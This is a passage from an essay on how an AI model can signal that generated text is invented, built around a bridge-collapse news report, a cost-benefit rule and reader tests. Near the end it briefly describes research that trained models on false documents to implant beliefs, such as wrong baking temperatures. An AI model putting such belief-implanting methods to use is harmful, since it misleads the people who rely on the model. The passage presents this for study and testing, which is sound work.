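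Many later readers are language models that summarise pages for people, and they may handle a warning badly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer with and without a negation in 37% to 71% of cases, answering "Madrid", for example, when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. The researchers tested questions, not labelled documents, so the result only suggests that a model might overlook "this did not happen" beside a false sentence. A placeholder avoids the problem because it leaves no false sentence to repeat.

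Metadata has a different weakness, because its reliability depends on who can edit it. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records attributed to two nonexistent journals on Zenodo, a repository that anyone with an account can upload to. The uploaders had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the service that registers each record's permanent identifier adds a timestamp that uploaders can't change, and 99% of those timestamps were from March or April 2026. A "generated" tag that the uploader can edit would be as unreliable as those publication dates.

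### A newspaper report of a bridge collapse

Suppose a user types "Write a newspaper report of a bridge collapse" and gives no purpose. The user might be a teacher who needs a reading exercise, a novelist, someone making a film prop, someone planning a hoax, or even someone who wants to read about a real collapse. A news report presents the place, date, death toll and quotations as true, but at this point the model has no evidence for any of them.

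The table shows four possible responses.

| Response | What the user believes | What a later reader believes |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic report set in a real town, with nothing added | Probably that it is invented, unless they wanted a real event | That the bridge collapsed, people died and witnesses said those words |
| The same report after "Here is a fictional news report" | That it is invented | The same as for the first response, if whoever copied it left out the opening line |
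| A report on the "Fictionville Bridge", with quotations from "Mayor Ann Example" | That it is invented | That this collapse didn't happen, though perhaps that bridges do fail in the way it describes |
| A report on a real collapse that the model has looked up, with links | That it happened as described | The same, and they can check if the links are still there |

The first response is risky even with sceptical readers. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a suspected AI-generated picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while it carried out inspections, delaying 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Hendy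 (2025) said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any "unsolicited and unconfirmed report".

Network Rail only had to think the damage in the picture might be real to lose 90 minutes. A written report would probably be less alarming, but if it named a real bridge and gave that day's date, it could lead to the same inspection.

The second response protects only the user, who already knew what they had asked for. The fourth is best for somebody who wants to know about real disasters, such as the 1967 collapse of the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, but it is useless to a novelist. The model could ask which the user wants, although many people would find that tiresome for such a short request.

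The third response is therefore the best default, with a sentence in the chat offering a real case or a more realistic version. A teacher can use it as it is. A film crew can say it needs a convincing prop, and the model can write one with a real-sounding town, since the audience will see it in a film. The invented names should appear in the headline and every few sentences after it, so that a copied paragraph still contains one. The model should also get the engineering right, because readers may pick up a false explanation of how bridges fail even from a report they know is invented.

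### When a signal is worth its cost

A simple rule can help to decide whether to add a signal. Let *p* be the chance that a reader misreads the text, *h* the harm if they do, *s* the share of misreadings that the signal prevents, and *c* what the signal costs the work. The signal is worth adding when

*p* × *h* × *s* > *c*.

Harm and burden have to be measured in the same unit, which here is one reader's annoyance at one clumsy sentence. All the numbers below are invented.

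Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story about a talking bridge. Young children believe many things, so let *p* be 0.1, but believing in a talking bridge does little harm, so let *h* be 1. A reminder halfway through that bridges can't talk might prevent half of these misreadings, for a benefit of 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The reminder also adds at least one clumsy sentence, a drawback of at least 1, so the model should leave it out. The harm would have to be more than 20 times greater to justify including it.

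A lecturer asks for an abstract of an invented drug trial to use in a statistics class. If the abstract circulates outside the class, perhaps three in ten readers will think the trial is real, and a few of them might change their treatment. Let the probability of a misreading, *p*, be 0.3 and the harm from a misreading, *h*, be 500. Putting "Invented trial" in the title and using "Examplomycin" instead of a plausible drug name might prevent 60% of the misreadings. The benefit is 0.3 × 500 × 0.6 = 90, compared with a drawback of perhaps 2. Even if the harm were 40 times smaller, the signal would still be worth adding.

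The rule also works for comparing two signals. If the model instead puts a sentence before the abstract, that sentence might prevent only 10% of misreadings, because most later readers won't see it. The benefit is then 15, which outweighs the drawback of adding the sentence but is far less than the benefit of the warnings inside the abstract.

Nobody knows the true values, and a model that calculated them to two decimal places would make its guesses look more precise than they are. The rule is more useful for showing which number a decision depends on. It also shows why users may add too few signals if the choice is left to them, since a signal can make their own sentence clumsy, while the harm from leaving it out falls on a stranger.

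Weighing the chance and harm of a misreading works better for single statements than for whole texts. If a talking bridge in a story teaches a child which wild berries are safe to eat, readers are likely to take that sentence as fact, and an error could seriously harm them. The model should get the berries right or leave them out rather than rely on a label.

### Three objections

Marking everything would spoil fiction and lead readers to ignore the marks. Broadcasters raised the first concern when the US hoax rule was under discussion. FCC (1992) records that CBS, NPR and NBC feared the rule would catch legitimate fictional programmes and asked for an exemption for dramatisations. The marking rule above largely avoids this problem because it leaves most fiction unmarked. The second concern is a reason to be even stricter about when to add a warning. If needless warnings make readers overlook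 the necessary ones, each needless warning lowers *s* everywhere else, which does more harm than one clumsy sentence.

Users can also delete the marks. A hoaxer can ask another model to replace "Fictionville" with "Lancaster" in seconds, and whoever backdated more than a thousand papers on Zenodo would not have left a warning in them. The marks mainly prevent accidental misreadings. They may still help a little against deception, because a user who asks a model to make an invented disaster look real, with today's date and a real bridge, gives it some evidence of the purpose. The model can then ask what the report is for, or decline.

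A more serious worry is that models may misjudge the genre. Language models have recognised the genre of finished texts fairly well for years. *ChatGPT* (2023), a study of automatic genre identification, describes earlier work in which models trained for the task identified genres even in unfamiliar collections and languages. But *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022) points out that researchers don't agree on what a genre is, and that web pages sometimes mix several.

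Models also make mistakes when writing in a genre. *Genre glitches and unexpected promotional phrases as a sign of AI writing* proposes the term "genre glitch" for a sudden switch in AI-assisted text, typically a promotional phrase full of sensory detail in an informative article. The definition is based on only two examples. In a milder case from Banting's comparison, Claude gave its literary essay an abstract and a "Literature Review" section, which critics seldom use.

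A short request is harder to classify than a finished text, because "Write up the bridge incident" could come from an engineer or a novelist. But the procedure doesn't depend heavily on naming the genre. A model that can't classify the request as a report or a story can still detect that the text will contain a death toll and that nobody has supplied one. It can also weigh the risk of asking a novelist an unnecessary question about the number of dead against the risk of putting an invented number in an engineer's official file.

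### Testing a signal on fresh readers

Developers should test a signal on people who haven't seen the prompt, because whether it works depends on how readers interpret the text. One group would read the bridge report with the signal and another without it. Some readers in each group should get the whole text and others a single paragraph, since people may see only an excerpt. The developers would then ask readers which statements they believe.

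The text should also contain some true statements, such as a correct account of how floods weaken a bridge's foundations. A good signal lowers readers' belief in the invented collapse but not in that account. General warnings about AI tend to make people doubt true and false items alike, which would look like a success in a test with only false statements.

Direct questions may not be enough, because people who have just read the word "fictional" can guess the expected answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Believe It or Not*, where they trained models on false documents, such as ones saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the models had adopted the claim or only repeated it, they set tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Human readers of the bridge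 report could plan a delivery route through the town, or estimate how many people had died in bridge accidents that year. Anyone who avoids the bridge has taken the report at least somewhat seriously, whatever they answered when asked directly.

Another group could test whether the signal survives copying. They would shorten the report for a newsletter, without instructions about the signal, and new readers would see only the newsletter. Language models could also be tested as both copiers and readers, since they now do much of this summarising. They shouldn't replace the human readers, though, because they may respond differently to a warning.

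If 40% of readers believe in the collapse without the signal and 20% with it, a test with a little over 80 people in each group would usually detect the difference. The estimate of *p* would then be 0.4, and *s* would be 0.5 because the signal prevented half of the misreadings. Teachers and novelists could rate how much the signal spoils the report, which would give a rough *c*. The harm would still be a matter of judgement, probably better left to railway inspectors than to the people who built the model.
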